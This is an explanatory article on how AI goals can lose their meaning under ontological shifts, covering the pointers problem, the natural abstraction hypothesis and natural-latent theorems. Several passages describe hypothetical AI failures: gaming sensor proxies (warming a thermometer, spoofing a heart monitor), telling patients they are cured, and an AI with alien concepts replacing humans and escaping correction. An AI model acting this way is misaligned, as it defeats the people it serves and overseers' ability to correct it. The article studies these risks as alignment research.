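# Natural abstractions as goal targets that keep their meaning as AI systems become more capable

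## How a goal can change its meaning when a system learns more

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. A developer states a goal in terms of certain concepts, but as the system learns, its picture of the world can change until those concepts no longer fit. Some researchers hope to avoid this by stating goals in terms of *natural abstractions*, high-level concepts such as "tree" that a wide range of learners in the same environment would arrive at. If every capable learner ends up with the concept, then a goal that uses it should still mean the same thing after the system has improved. How much this would help depends on how a goal loses its meaning.

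### Goals, models and the things they are about

Suppose a building's owner tells the system that runs the heating to keep the tank at 20 °C, and a hospital tells the system that manages a ward to keep the patients alive.

Either system needs a *world model*, the part of it that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. The heating system's model might contain a tank, a heater, the room outside, and a rule for how fast the water cools when the heater is off. The model's *ontology* is the set of concepts or variables it uses, here the tank, heater and room. An ontology is like a vocabulary, so two heating systems could share one and still predict different cooling rates.

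Some of the model's variables are *observables*, quantities that it predicts and that someone can check against data, such as the thermometer's reading. The temperature of the water is a *latent variable*, which no sensor measures directly. The model includes it to explain the thermometer's reading and why a second thermometer on the far side agrees. On the ward, the trace on the heart monitor is an observable, and whether the patient is alive is a latent variable. Human thinking has the same structure. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that even rocks and cars are latent variables, because the eye receives only light and the mind infers the rest.

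The *referent* of a concept or goal is the thing in the world that it is about, here the warmth of the actual water in the basement. To decide whether to switch on the heater, the system uses its model to predict the result of each choice and scores the predictions against the goal. The score is computed only from variables in the model, not from the water itself. The goal is therefore defined on the variable "temperature of the tank", which, if all goes well, refers to the warmth of the water.

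Learning can break the connection between a goal and what it refers to, though most learning does not. If the system learns that the tank loses heat faster in January, it updates a number but keeps the same concepts. Del Rivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes changes in beliefs about particular things, such as coming to believe that a dog named Fido exists, from changes in which someone abandons a whole class of things or reconceives what they basically are. Only the second kind is an *ontological shift*, a change in the concepts themselves. For example, eighteenth-century chemists explained heat as a fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and nineteenth-century physicists replaced it with the motion of molecules. The goal "keep the caloric in the tank constant" turned out to refer to nothing, but a goal about the tank's temperature would have kept its meaning.

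This matters to anyone who has to vouch for a system, because an earlier audit may no longer apply. Suppose an auditor examined the heating system last year and confirmed that its temperature variable tracked the water's temperature and guided the system's actions. Her finding applies only to that goal combined with that model. If the system has learned more since then, the variable named in the goal may have disappeared or come to represent something slightly different, even if the goal's wording is the same. Rereading the goal will not reveal this. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, a system is likely to find a more efficient way to represent the same objects long before it discovers new laws of physics, and that alone can change what a goal means. A developer who trains a successor from scratch replaces all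 the internal variables at once.

### Loud failures and quiet ones

Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins. Its utility function, which scores how good each possible state of the world is, takes those objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function can't process particles, so the program crashes.

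If a system crashes when its goal stops making sense, its owner at least notices. Arbital describes a case in which nothing crashes. An agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know only the physics of about 1900, so they limit it to hypotheses on which the universe consists of classical atoms. Experiments then reveal nuclei and quantum effects. The simplest hypothesis the agent can still consider is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent then acts to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the supposed simulation, with effects on the real universe that are hard to predict. The example is deliberately unrealistic, since the agent has unlimited computing power, but it shows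 that a utility function can keep returning numbers, and the agent can keep acting on them, after the goal no longer refers to anything real. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, raises the same worry that changes of ontology in general could go undetected until they cause harm.

One way to avoid this problem is to state the goal in terms of observables, since the format of the sensor data stays fixed whatever theory the system adopts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers this approach and cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which maximises the values that arrive in a reward channel. But a system told to "keep the thermometer at 20 °C" could put the thermometer in a cup of lukewarm water, and one told to "keep the heart trace regular" could attach a signal generator to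 the monitor. The reading is only a proxy, a quantity that normally goes along with the target. De Blanc rejects the approach because builders care about what the agent does to its environment. The goal then has to be about latent variables, which an ontological shift disturbs.

### The pointers problem

People are in the same position as the heating system. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. They can want a person who went missing ten years ago to have had a good life, even though they will never find out. Yet "happy" and "person" are variables in their own models. Wentworth describes this using a standard Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action with the highest expected value of *u*(*X*). *X* is all the variables in the agent's model, most of them latent, and *u* is its utility function. The agent cares about the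 true value of *u*(*X*) but can only compute an estimate. Because *u* takes the model's variables as its inputs, it is unclear whether a true value exists outside the model.

The *pointers problem* is to find which things in the world, or which variables in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond" precisely. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of the worlds contains a genocide that the pictures mostly miss. The AI may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. Calling this a mistake assumes there is a fact about what the person values beyond their estimate from the pictures, and specifying that fact requires a solution to the pointers problem.

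An AI that tries to help someone could plan with that person's model of the world, but its predictions would then inherit the person's errors. If it plans with a better model, that model may lack the variables that the person's values depend on. Sometimes nothing in the better model corresponds to them. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, which probably don't exist. Wentworth is more hopeful about the concept of a tree. Examining one tree gives information about others, so the concept helps with prediction, and an alien with a very different model could find it too.

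Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, thinks it is nearly right for the AI to look for the best translation between the human's model and its own. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition behind the symptoms, while many psychologists regard it as a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. An AI with the more detailed picture might have no variable for depression. It could then do harm by settling for the next best thing, which might be convincing patients that they are cured. Demski would rather have the system fail gracefully when no good translation exists.

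Demski also considers someone who has justified honesty and diligence all their life as ways to please their ancestors' ghosts, and who then learns that there are no ghosts. They could keep the virtues and drop the justification, drop both, or try to work out which of their values the ghost stories had distorted. Comparing the old model with the new one does not settle which response is right. Demski concludes that such a person needs philosophical help, and that an AI should use whichever models track the things people care about by people's own standards, much as a patient may trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgement of their depression over their own. That seems right for the hard cases, but it leaves open how many cases are hard. If most of the things people care about are more like trees than ghosts, translating goals from the old model to the new one would solve much of the problem.

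### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc's earlier paper treats the simpler case of a single agent that revises its own model of the world. The agent has a utility function *U* over the states of its old model and now has reason to trust a new model, whose states have no utilities. De Blanc proposes a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, so that a new state *s* has utility *U*(φ(*s*)). The map may also assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, in which case its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

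The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has one table of probabilities for how every action changes the state and another for what the sensors show in each state. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should be close to an exact match.

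To find such a map, his program searches for φ together with a second map from old to new, so that either model can be used in place of the other. If φ translates a state of the new model into the old one, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and the second map translates that prediction back, the result should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about the sensors. The program measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adjusts both maps step by step to reduce the total.

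De Blanc tried this on a small example. An agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells, can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The search got stuck in different places from different starting points, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility |
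|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as common sense recommends. But this example is easy for the method, because the sensors detect the right end in both models. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, which looks the same to the agent as its neighbour on the right. The same map would then give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from how the two corridors line up, but whether the middle cell is half as good depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell, and the map doesn't contain that information.

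De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and acknowledges that it is too slow for large models. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different sizes to others. In practice, he imagines the programmer translating the utility function in advance into every model in a prepared family, which does not help with a model nobody foresaw. The method also needs both models as explicit tables, which a large neural network does not provide.

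### The two goals at the level of molecules

The heating system's model could instead contain only molecules, their positions and their velocities. A tank of a thousand litres holds about 3 × 10²⁸ molecules, and the new model has no variable for temperature. But the average energy of the molecules' motion from place to place is proportional to the absolute temperature, and 20 °C corresponds to about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. The goal therefore becomes to hold that average steady. If the heater has warmed only the top of the tank, someone has to decide which molecules to average over, but most reasonable choices would satisfy the owner.

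The goal has to be translated again when the agent learns quantum mechanics. De Blanc shows this with a goal of this kind, keeping the temperature steady in some region, and an agent that at first knows only classical physics. In quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so their movement can't define temperature. Statistical mechanics has a more general definition, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy, and with it the goal survives again. But physicists had to find that definition, and nothing in the agent's utility function would have produced it.

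The patients are harder to locate in the new model. A molecular model detailed enough to predict the ward would contain all the information about them, in the sense that Wentworth (2020) describes in *Alignment By Default*, but it would not specify which arrangements of molecules are the patients. A list of molecules would not work, because a living body constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings. The system needs a pattern, and a rule for when the pattern counts as alive. The rule is easy to apply to a patient who is sitting up and talking, or to a body a week after death. It is harder to apply to a patient whose heart has stopped during surgery while a machine circulates the blood, or to a body on a ventilator whose brain has ceased to function. The new ontology replaces the old yes-or-no variable with a continuous range of arrangements that has no line between alive and dead.

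Arbital argues that drawing such a line is a value judgment. An AI built to make diamonds has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon once it learns about neutrons. People face the same kind of question about chimpanzees once they learn that minds have parts, because chimpanzees have some parts of a human mind and lack others. If Arbital is right, comparing models can't settle what "alive" means in borderline cases, however good the models are. It might still settle whether nearly everyone on the ward is alive.

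Replacing the whole model with molecules is an extreme case. Dai observes that people instead keep their everyday concepts and add physics where it helps, so nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts this will work in a future where minds can be copied and merged. A practical AI system would probably also work at several levels, with molecules for chemistry and patients for the ward, because simulating every molecule would take far too much computation. Its goal would then keep its meaning as long as the higher level kept its concepts. De Blanc expected some continuity because two models of the same reality should each resemble it, and so resemble each other. This does not protect every concept, since physicists abandoned caloric. Are there concepts that any better model of the same world must still contain?

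## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, believes that many such concepts exist and that people already use them. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he breaks this belief into three claims and suggests an experiment for each.

| Claim | Content | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds everything about it that matters far away | Simulate something realistic in detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts fits into a few variables |
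| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language | Run the same kind of simulation and check whether people recognise the summaries |
| Convergence | Learners of many different designs find and use roughly the same summaries | Train a system in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter knows, and look for them inside it |

Each claim could fail without the others. The world might abstract well while everyday concepts depend on something else, such as human evolutionary history. Or people might use the right summaries while machines use different ones. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and hopes eventually to prove theorems about convergence. If all three hold, an AI will share people's concepts of the things their values are about, such as trees, cars and other people. The hypothesis does not claim that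 the AI will care about these things too.

### What survives at a distance

An oak with three tonnes of water in it contains about 10²⁹ water molecules, each with a position and a velocity. Almost none of this matters to a person on the opposite hillside, who could never detect a change in the position of one molecule or the pattern of the bark. The few facts that matter at that distance are where the tree stands, how tall it is, whether it is alive, and that it is an oak, which lets the person infer how it will look in winter and which seeds it will drop. People who call the object a tree keep facts of this kind and throw away the rest. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth uses "abstraction" in this sense, for a summary of the information that is relevant far away.

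The other details disappear because each part of the physical world directly affects only its neighbours. A molecule in the trunk can influence an observer only through the wood, bark and air between them, and at every step its influence mixes with the motion of other molecules. Chaos speeds up the loss. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes billiard balls that bounce without losing energy, where any uncertainty about their direction roughly doubles with each collision. At that rate an error of one nanometre grows to about a metre after thirty collisions. But the total energy, the number of balls and the size of the table stay the same, and physicists describe a gas by the same few quantities.

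Wentworth finds across the sciences that a small number of variables is often enough to predict how a system behaves. The atoms in a gear move in countless ways, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. The speed of a sled could depend on the phase of the moon or on a curse, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen variables gets the same speed every time. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

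He also has a mathematical result, the *telephone theorem*, named after the children's game of whispering a message down a line. It concerns a chain of variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, in which each depends only on the one before. The information that Xₙ carries about X₁ can't increase as *n* grows, because each step can lose information about X₁ but can't add any. It also can't fall below zero, so it levels off. From then on, neighbouring variables support almost exactly the same forecast of X₁. That forecast passes down the chain nearly unchanged, while all other information about X₁ is lost.

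Suppose the message is a single yes or no and each player repeats it correctly 99 times in 100. After a hundred players the message is right about 57% of the time, and after five hundred it is hardly better than a coin toss. Only information that the players copy almost perfectly gets through a very long line.

Each link in the chain can be any boundary that separates an inner part of the world from the rest, provided that the inner part affects the rest only through the boundary. The chain therefore need not be a line through space. "Far away" means beyond many such boundaries, which can mean later in time as well as more distant in space. Different directions can carry different information. For example, if an aerial on a house beams out an episode of *The Simpsons*, people can recover the episode anywhere within one cone of air but nowhere else.

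### Why a limited learner would use the summaries

Like the molecular model of the hospital ward, a perfect simulation of the hillside would predict correctly without any variable for the oak, so accurate prediction doesn't by itself produce a simple tree concept. But Wentworth points out in *Alignment By Default* that neural networks of several designs, trained only to predict their data, contain a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, that tracks whether a picture contains trees.

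Unlike the simulation, the networks can't keep track of everything. A learner with limited memory can't store 10²⁹ positions, and its senses couldn't supply them. It has to discard nearly everything, and if it discards the wrong things, it predicts badly. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can predict how the cat's position and direction will affect it, but not how the movements of individual hairs will. An animal with quite different aims would also need to know the cat's position and direction.

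Nate Soares, who worked on this question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, uses a box of gas to explain why a far more powerful system could still need the summaries. The task is to predict the velocity of one particle a long time from now. Someone who understands the physics can give only a range of likely velocities, calculated from the average energy. A much more intelligent system with slightly imperfect measurements can do no better. To beat that answer, it would need almost perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power to simulate every collision. Extra intelligence brings no improvement across the wide range of abilities between the physicist's and that level, and every system in the range has to use energy or something equivalent. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are like energy to some degree, though they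 are much messier.

Wentworth sees another hint of natural abstractions in how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures. A child who considered every possible way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about that many labelled examples, but children manage with one or two. They must therefore start with strong expectations about the kind of thing a word can mean, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions explain those expectations. The expectations could also come from similarities between human brains, in which case a machine with a different design might not share them. The argument therefore supports agreement among people better than agreement between people and AI systems.

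### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the hypothesis is that many different learners share some concepts. To refute it, someone would have to train many different systems in the same environment and find that their concepts overlap no more than expected by chance. That result seems unlikely, given cases such as energy in the box of gas.

In his slides, Wentworth makes the stronger claim that most human concepts are natural abstractions. Finding many ordinary words with no counterpart in other capable learners would count against it. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets the project's final aim as an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment, as a thermometer finds the temperature. Running this algorithm on the real world would test human-compatibility directly, and if it returned summaries that people did not recognise, human-compatibility would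 be false.

Wentworth has not built the thermometer. In an early simulation in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, three variables seemed to hold all the information about one region that was relevant to either of two others. Two of the three were nearly the same for both, with correlations of about 0.996. This was encouraging evidence for abstractability in one simulated system, but the method relied on linear approximations and, according to Chan, Lang and Jenner, did not work out.

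A few mismatches would not refute the claim about most concepts, since Wentworth allows that people sometimes miss the natural boundaries. When the AXRP interviewer raised whales, which people used to class as fish, Wentworth replied that they are at the edge of both groups, with a body shape more like a fish's but the genes and metabolism of a mammal. To find a mismatch, he would look for a word that constantly causes confusion because no two people who use it have quite the same concept.

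The strongest version of the hypothesis is that every capable mind shares these concepts. A single capable system that lacked one of them would refute it, unless the system had simply not had the chance to learn the concept. A person who has never seen snow, for example, has no concept of it but will acquire one after seeing a little. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore frame the claim in terms of what general-purpose learners can learn, not what they currently use. A counterexample would be a capable system that had been through ten snowy winters, had reason to predict them, and still had nothing like the concept "snow". Wentworth has not settled which minds he means. His working answer in 2023 was distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, which include evolved animals and probably trained neural networks.

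Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out that the hypothesis assumes natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A learner could track a gear's speed of rotation ω and its temperature T, or it could track a mixture such as 2ω + 3T. Because the weights can vary smoothly, there are infinitely many mixtures, each of which keeps slightly different information. If every learner settled on its own mixture, they would all be using information that survives at a distance but would not share a concept.

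### Do concepts depend on the observer?

Some critics think that when two systems share concepts, it is because the systems are alike, not because of a structure in the world. If one learner has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". A system's needs also affect which concepts it forms. Honeybees collect nectar, so they have a dance that tells other bees where the flowers are. People had no concept of this dance until a few of them spent years studying bees.

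Critics use an imaginary game to isolate the effect of goals on concepts. Two programs each play on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares and can change the color of one square at a time. Both see the whole grid, and both must be too short to list a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. One program scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The first will presumably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle", although they differ only in their goals. If learners share concepts only when they have similar senses, memory, surroundings and goals, the hypothesis starts to resemble the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

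The game is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because its grid contains nothing to summarise. The colours start out random, so no square carries information about any other, and the only boundaries come from the scoring rules. The parts of an oak, by contrast, carry information about each other whatever anyone wants from the tree. Defenders of the hypothesis add that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. They also expect learners to use different subsets of the same natural abstractions, so a system with a black-and-white camera can lack colour concepts without being a counterexample. People with different senses can also share concepts, as deaf-blind people who have learned to follow speech by touch use the same concepts as everyone else.

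The objection about scale is harder to answer. Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise to an observer in another galaxy. The summary therefore depends on how far away the observer is and over what period they need to predict. A system that planned in microseconds or millennia might keep different facts than people do. Evidence from current AI systems can't settle this, because they learn from photographs and text that people made at a human scale. The same doubt applies to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that AI models' representations of the world become more alike as the models grow.

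### What the theorems prove

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out full proofs of the telephone theorem and one other result. They agreed that short summaries describe the universe well at large distances, and they thought the subject was important for alignment. But they found the theorems supported little of the hypothesis. Nobody had proved that learners would use the information that survives over large distances, that this information divides into discrete concepts, or that there is only a small amount of it.

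Wentworth had written that abstractability was "now basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. The reviewers objected that abstractability is a claim about dimension, so the theorem left out the essential part. Wentworth conceded that he had been a bit overexcited and had claimed too much. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that few quantities survive perfectly, and he no longer thought this was true in general.

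Another gap is that Wentworth's theorems don't account for the form in which a system holds its information. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A file scrambled this way still contains every bit of the original by the measures these theorems use, but nobody can read it. Two AI systems could likewise hold identical information about trees and have no workable translation between them. Wentworth agreed and said that this had become his main line of work.

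Wentworth did not concede an objection about the choice of variables. If natural abstractions are facts that many parts of a system share, they seem to depend on how someone divides the system into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. The position of each reveals which side the other is on, so the two positions share that information. If we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the two variables no longer share that information. Wentworth answered that physics determines how to divide the system, because things interact with what is near them in space and time, and that it makes no sense to use variables that combine distant places. One reviewer was not convinced, since physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass.

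Soares shares the hope behind the project, but his review was harsher. He questioned Wentworth at length about a related theorem on information that many variables share, and found that it held only for an infinite number of variables. He then gave an example where the infinite case did not match the limit of the finite cases. He therefore learned nothing from the theorem about windows, since there are finitely many of them. He also examined a result that connects short summaries to a convenient family of probability distributions. It assumes that a short summary exists, which was what he wanted to understand. He concluded that Wentworth has good intuitions but oversells technical results that are suggestive at best.

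Soares suspects that any definition loose enough to include windows will also include a great many other natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. Two minds could then both use natural abstractions but share few of them. Wentworth has since acknowledged that the finite case was harder than he expected, and he has returned to the formal problem in later work with David Lorell on natural latents. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic.

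### If AI systems think in alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is far more pessimistic about AI than Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says most of the difference comes from Yudkowsky expecting AI systems to have fundamentally alien ontologies, at least where it matters. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

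Wentworth considers an extreme case in which a superhuman AI can't represent human concepts faithfully at all, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. The AI can't follow instructions reliably because it can't represent what the words mean. If it cares about keeping humans around, it cares about its own concept of "humans", and it may replace people with something that fits that concept and uses fewer resources. *Corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it, also fails unless even alien minds happen to share the concept. Interpretability research, which tries to read a network's concepts from its internal activity, can find only rough correlations. The mismatch also grows as systems become more capable. Under these assumptions, he considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable.

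A less extreme possibility is that a translation exists but is so long that developers would have to instil it with great precision. If the hypothesis is broadly true, most human concepts have short translations, and all of these approaches become possible again.

A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that an AI with no access to human concepts could not learn from human books either. It would have to spend time rebuilding science from its own experiments, and it would be bad at manipulating people. This is a fair objection to the extreme case, but it is weaker against the milder case, in which the AI understands electrons perfectly well but has a distorted idea of what people mean by "human".

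Yudkowsky's reply was closer to the milder case. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, and expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of whoever applies them. He guessed that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that machine learning can reliably point a system at any target its builders choose, even when the system has an adequate concept of the target. Wentworth responded that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He has more hope for methods such as finding the part of a trained network that searches for plans and changing what it searches for.

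## Natural latents: when one model's concept must exist in another's

The disagreement over alien concepts would be easier to settle if someone could prove that any good predictor must have certain concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove something close to this in *Natural Latents*. They describe a class of latent variables that can always be recovered from another agent's model if the two agents make the same predictions and both models meet some further conditions.

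### Same predictions, different latent variables

Alice and Bob each have a world model, which is a probability distribution over some observables and some latent variables. Two of the observables are X₁ and X₂. For the water tank, X₁ could be everything the instruments record on the near side and X₂ everything they record on the far side. Alice and Bob have both learned enough to give the same probability to every combination of values:

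P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

They can still explain the readings differently. Alice might use the temperature of the water, and Bob the positions and velocities of its molecules. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. So checking an AI system's predictions, however thoroughly, does not show that the system has any particular human concept.

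Alice wants to know whether her latent variable, *A*, is a function of Bob's latent variable, *B*, meaning that each value of *B* goes with only one value of *A*. If *A* is the temperature in Celsius, it is a function of *B* when *B* is the temperature in Fahrenheit, but not when *B* only distinguishes hot water from cold, because "hot" covers many temperatures. Alice can't inspect Bob's model, so she needs a condition on *A* that she can check in her own model and that works for any *B* he might use.

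### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable *L* *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent of each other for anyone who knows *L*:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

The early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help to predict the later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the later rolls from the early ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate between X₁ and X₂, which means that each latent fully explains the correlation between the two sides of the tank.

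The other condition needs a measure of uncertainty. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains on average for someone who knows X:

H(Y | X) = − Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y | x), summed over all pairs of values x and y

It is 1 bit if Y is a fair coin toss independent of X, and 0 if X determines Y.

A latent variable *L* is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Equivalently, L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, or H(L | X₁) = H(L | X₂) = 0. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, and any one patch of the frame is enough to work out the bicycle's colour.

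Either condition can hold without the other. You can learn little about a die's bias from one roll. The colour of the bicycle is easy to tell from each patch but doesn't explain everything the patches have in common, such as the evening light. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it satisfies both conditions.

Real data rarely satisfies either condition exactly, so each condition has an error. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | L), the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once *L* is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂).

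### A valve behind unreliable sensors

Suppose a valve is open or closed with equal probability. There is one sensor on each side of it, and each independently gives the wrong reading 10% of the time. Alice's latent variable is the true state of the valve. It mediates exactly, because the sensors' errors have nothing to do with each other. But someone who sees only the near sensor is left with this much uncertainty about the valve:

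H(valve | X₁) = − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

That is nearly half of the one bit they started with, so the valve is not a natural latent.

Alice can't fix this by choosing a different variable. An exactly redundant variable must be computable from either reading alone. All four combinations of readings can occur, so only a constant qualifies. But a constant doesn't mediate, because it can't explain why the sensors agree 82% of the time. These two readings therefore have no exact natural latent.

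The remaining uncertainty falls quickly with more readings. It is 0.14 bits with three independent readings per side, about 0.005 bits with nine, and about 10⁻²³ bits with a hundred. With a hundred, a majority vote on either side almost always gives the state of the valve. Whether the valve is a natural latent therefore depends on how much the readings on each side reveal about it.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

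Wentworth and Lorell's main tool is a theorem about two latent variables, a mediator *M* and a redundant variable *R*. If *M* mediates between X₁ and X₂, and X₁ and X₂ each determine *R*, then *R* is a function of *M*. Intuitively, *M* must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and that includes *R*.

A short calculation proves the exact case. Let *p* be the probability that *R* = *r* when the mediator *M* has the value *m*. One person computes *R* from X₁ and another computes it from X₂. Given *M* = *m*, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the probability that both people get *r* is *p* × *p*. But they always get the same answer, so this probability is also *p*. Therefore *p* = *p*², which means *p* is 0 or 1. This holds for every *r*, so each value of *M* leaves exactly one possible value of *R*.

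The approximate version puts a limit on how much uncertainty about *R* can remain:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

To see why, suppose someone who knows *M* then learns X₁. Their remaining uncertainty about *R* is at most H(R | X₁). X₁ can remove the rest only by revealing something about X₂ that *M* left out (the first term) or something about *R* that X₂ doesn't settle (the last term). In Wentworth and Lorell's notation, the bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. If the conditions are only slightly violated, the conclusion therefore still approximately holds, which matters because almost every realistic case is approximate.

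A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same X₁ and X₂, each latent is a function of the other, so they differ only in labelling, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Wentworth and Lorell think this gives learners a reason to use natural latents. A system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel has an incentive to pass on the smallest mediator. A system that must still work when some of its inputs fail has an incentive to rely on redundant information. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

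### When Alice can be sure

If Alice's latent *A* is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent *B* is a mediator by assumption, so Alice is guaranteed that *A* is a function of *B*, whichever mediator Bob chose.

The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. Given X₁, this latent is constant and therefore independent of X₂, so it mediates between X₁ and X₂. For the guarantee to cover this choice, *A* must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so *A* must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if it is natural.

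The guarantee can fail in the valve example if there is only one sensor per side. Bob could believe that the near sensor shows "open" or "closed" at random and that the far sensor copies it with an 18% error rate. His model has no valve, but it gives every combination of readings the same probability as Alice's. His latent variable is the near reading itself, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her valve. Both readings together, which are all the variables in his model, still leave about 0.26 bits, so his model doesn't determine whether her valve is open.

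Bob's model is strange, and few people would adopt it. The converse depends on letting him choose any mediator. If he also had to prefer simple explanations or account for a third sensor, he might have to posit a valve. A concept that fails the test may therefore still be shared in practice. Wentworth and Lorell claim that, without further constraints on Bob, only natural latents are guaranteed to exist in his model.

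Even when the guarantee holds, Bob may not have the same concept as Alice. If his latent variable is the full record of the near side of the tank, it determines the temperature, but his model may have no separate variable for temperature. The theorem also sets no limit on how much work it would take to extract Alice's variable from his, so extracting it could be as impractical as reading the scrambled file.

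### Carol's coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example numerically. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ is the first batch of flips and X₂ is the second. The mediator *M* is the bias, and *R* is the median of the first batch.

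The mediation error is zero, because the flips are independent for anyone who knows the bias. The first batch settles *R* exactly. The second batch almost always has the same winner, and the uncertainty that remains is:

H(R | X₂) ≈ 0.058 bits

This number is plausible because a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the winner only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6% of the coins Carol considers possible meet that condition. Those cases have up to one bit of uncertainty each, and the rest have almost none.

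The theorem then limits the remaining uncertainty about the winner, for someone who knows the bias, to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 is enough, which follows immediately from the three-term formula because two of its terms are zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the limit is roughly three times too high, but it is still small next to the one bit that the winner contains.

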